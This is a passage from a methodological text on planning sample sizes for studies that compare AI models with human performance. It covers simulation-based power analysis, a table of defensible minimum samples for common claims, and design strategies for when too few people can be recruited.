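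*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used simulation to choose its sample size. It tested whether the detail and confidence of an AI's answer affect how readily people change their minds. It fitted a mixed-effects model to a pilot study of 57 people, then simulated studies of 100 to 500 people. At 300 people, power exceeded 80% for all the effects of interest, and the final sample was 304. Basing the variances on a pilot is sensible, but taking the effect sizes from it is riskier because a pilot of 57 people can easily exaggerate them.

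A simulation's results are only as reliable as its assumptions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) planned a comparison of people, an AI system and teams of both. In an earlier study, people had been 80.6% accurate and the AI 87.7%. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations per setting and concluded that 250 samples would give 90% power to detect the difference between people and the AI.

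However, they used a logistic regression coefficient of −1.461 from the earlier study as the effect size. Applying that coefficient directly to an accuracy of 87.7% would put people at 62% instead of 80.6%. Such coefficients can exceed what the raw accuracies imply when the original analysis allowed for large differences among people and among items, but a simulation then has to include equally large differences. Researchers should therefore check that their simulated data reproduce the accuracies they expect. A standard calculation from the accuracies gives about 550 independent answers per group, and using the same items for both groups would reduce that number.

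### Minimum samples for common claims

The table lists these results with figures from earlier sections. Numbers marked "derived" follow mathematically from the stated assumptions, and those marked "rule of thumb" rest on experience or on a few datasets. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for 80% power, fixed items and a standard deviation of 12 points in people's scores.

| Claim | What to sample | Defensible minimum | Assumption it depends on | Basis |
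|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human average is known to within 5 points | People | 25 | Random sample | Derived |
| The model differs from the average person | People | 48 | True gap of 5 points | Derived |
| The model is equivalent to the average person within 5 points | People | 51, or about 100 | True gap of zero, or of 2 points | Derived |
| The model differs from people on items of this kind | People and items | 100 people and 600 items | True gap of 5 points, and the variances in the simulation example | Derived |
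| The model is better than 95% of experts | Experts | 59 | Random panel, and the model beats everyone on it | Derived |
| People prefer one model to another | Judgments | 196 | True split of 60 to 40, and one judgment per person | Derived |
| The model predicts people's average ratings | Raters per item | 6, or 16 | Target reliability of 0.8, and an ICC of 0.4, or of 0.2 | Derived, but the target is a rule of thumb |
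| The same claim, for other items of this kind | Items | 100 | A correlation near 0.7, known to within about 0.1 | Derived, but the precision is a rule of thumb |
| One system's outputs are better on average than another's | Items | One rating per item, on as many items as possible | Cheap items and trained raters | Rule of thumb |
| The model's spread of answers matches people's | Ratings per item | 20 to 50 | The analysis corrects for the remaining noise | Rule of thumb |
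| The model makes the same errors as people | Trials and people | 1,000 trials per person, with no established number of people | Accuracy not far above 75% | Rule of thumb |

None of these numbers makes up for a biased sample.

### When there are not enough people

Specialists and speakers of rare languages may be impossible to recruit in these numbers. Good design can then make each person's data more informative.

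The easiest improvement is to give the model and the people the same items, so that neither gets a harder set overall. When people rate outputs, the same person should rate every system's output for a given input, so that a harsh rater is equally harsh to all of them. In the English-German data of Riley and colleagues, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs to raters freely. They also suggest, more tentatively, subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This helped most in studies where raters had judged different inputs or very unequal numbers of items.

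Earlier data can supply quantities that a small sample estimates poorly, especially how much people differ. With five people and an observed standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the average extends 15 points either way. If a large earlier study of similar people had already established a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval would extend only 10.5 points. For rating studies, Card and colleagues publish variances from several large datasets as a starting point, not as values to copy blindly.

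A hierarchical model, a kind of mixed-effects model, can borrow information in the same way within one study. Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks, each with three different experts. Three scores give a very poor estimate of how much experts vary, so the interval for one task's average extends 2.5 standard deviations either way. If experts vary by a similar amount on every task, the model can estimate that amount from all 24 scores, and the interval shrinks to 1.2 standard deviations either way. The narrower interval is reliable only if that assumption holds, and three experts per task are too few to check it.

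Running the model more times does little to make up for having too few people. Showing equivalence within half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 35 people even when the model's score is known exactly, so a study with 20 people can't reach that power with any number of runs. Shieh gives a rule for the cheapest design when two groups vary equally. Applied here, the number of model runs per human attempt should be the square root of the cost of a human attempt divided by the cost of a run. In the benchmark of AI research by Jaffe and Sherburn, a human attempt cost 32 times as much as a model's, so the best design would have about six model runs for each human attempt. Beyond that ratio, money would be better spent on more people than on more runs.

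If the sample is still too small, the paper should report its minimum detectable effect. For a model with a known score, this is about 2.8 standard deviations divided by √n, or slightly more in very small samples. Lee recommends calling a comparison underpowered when the budget cannot cover the required number of judgments.

Lakens suggests that researchers who have no theoretical or practical basis for an equivalence margin could use the smallest margin their sample has the power to test. With 20 people and a standard deviation of 12 points, that would be about 8 points. This is useful for describing what the study can do, but the method gives smaller studies wider margins, so it can't show that a gap of 8 points is unimportant.

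The remaining option is to claim less. A study of 20 radiologists at one hospital may be too small to show that a model equals radiologists in general. It could still show that the model scored higher than 17 of the 20 on a particular set of scans, which requires no assumption about other radiologists. It might also show that the model is at most 10 points worse than the average for similar radiologists, which takes fewer people than showing equivalence and may be all the hospital needs to know.
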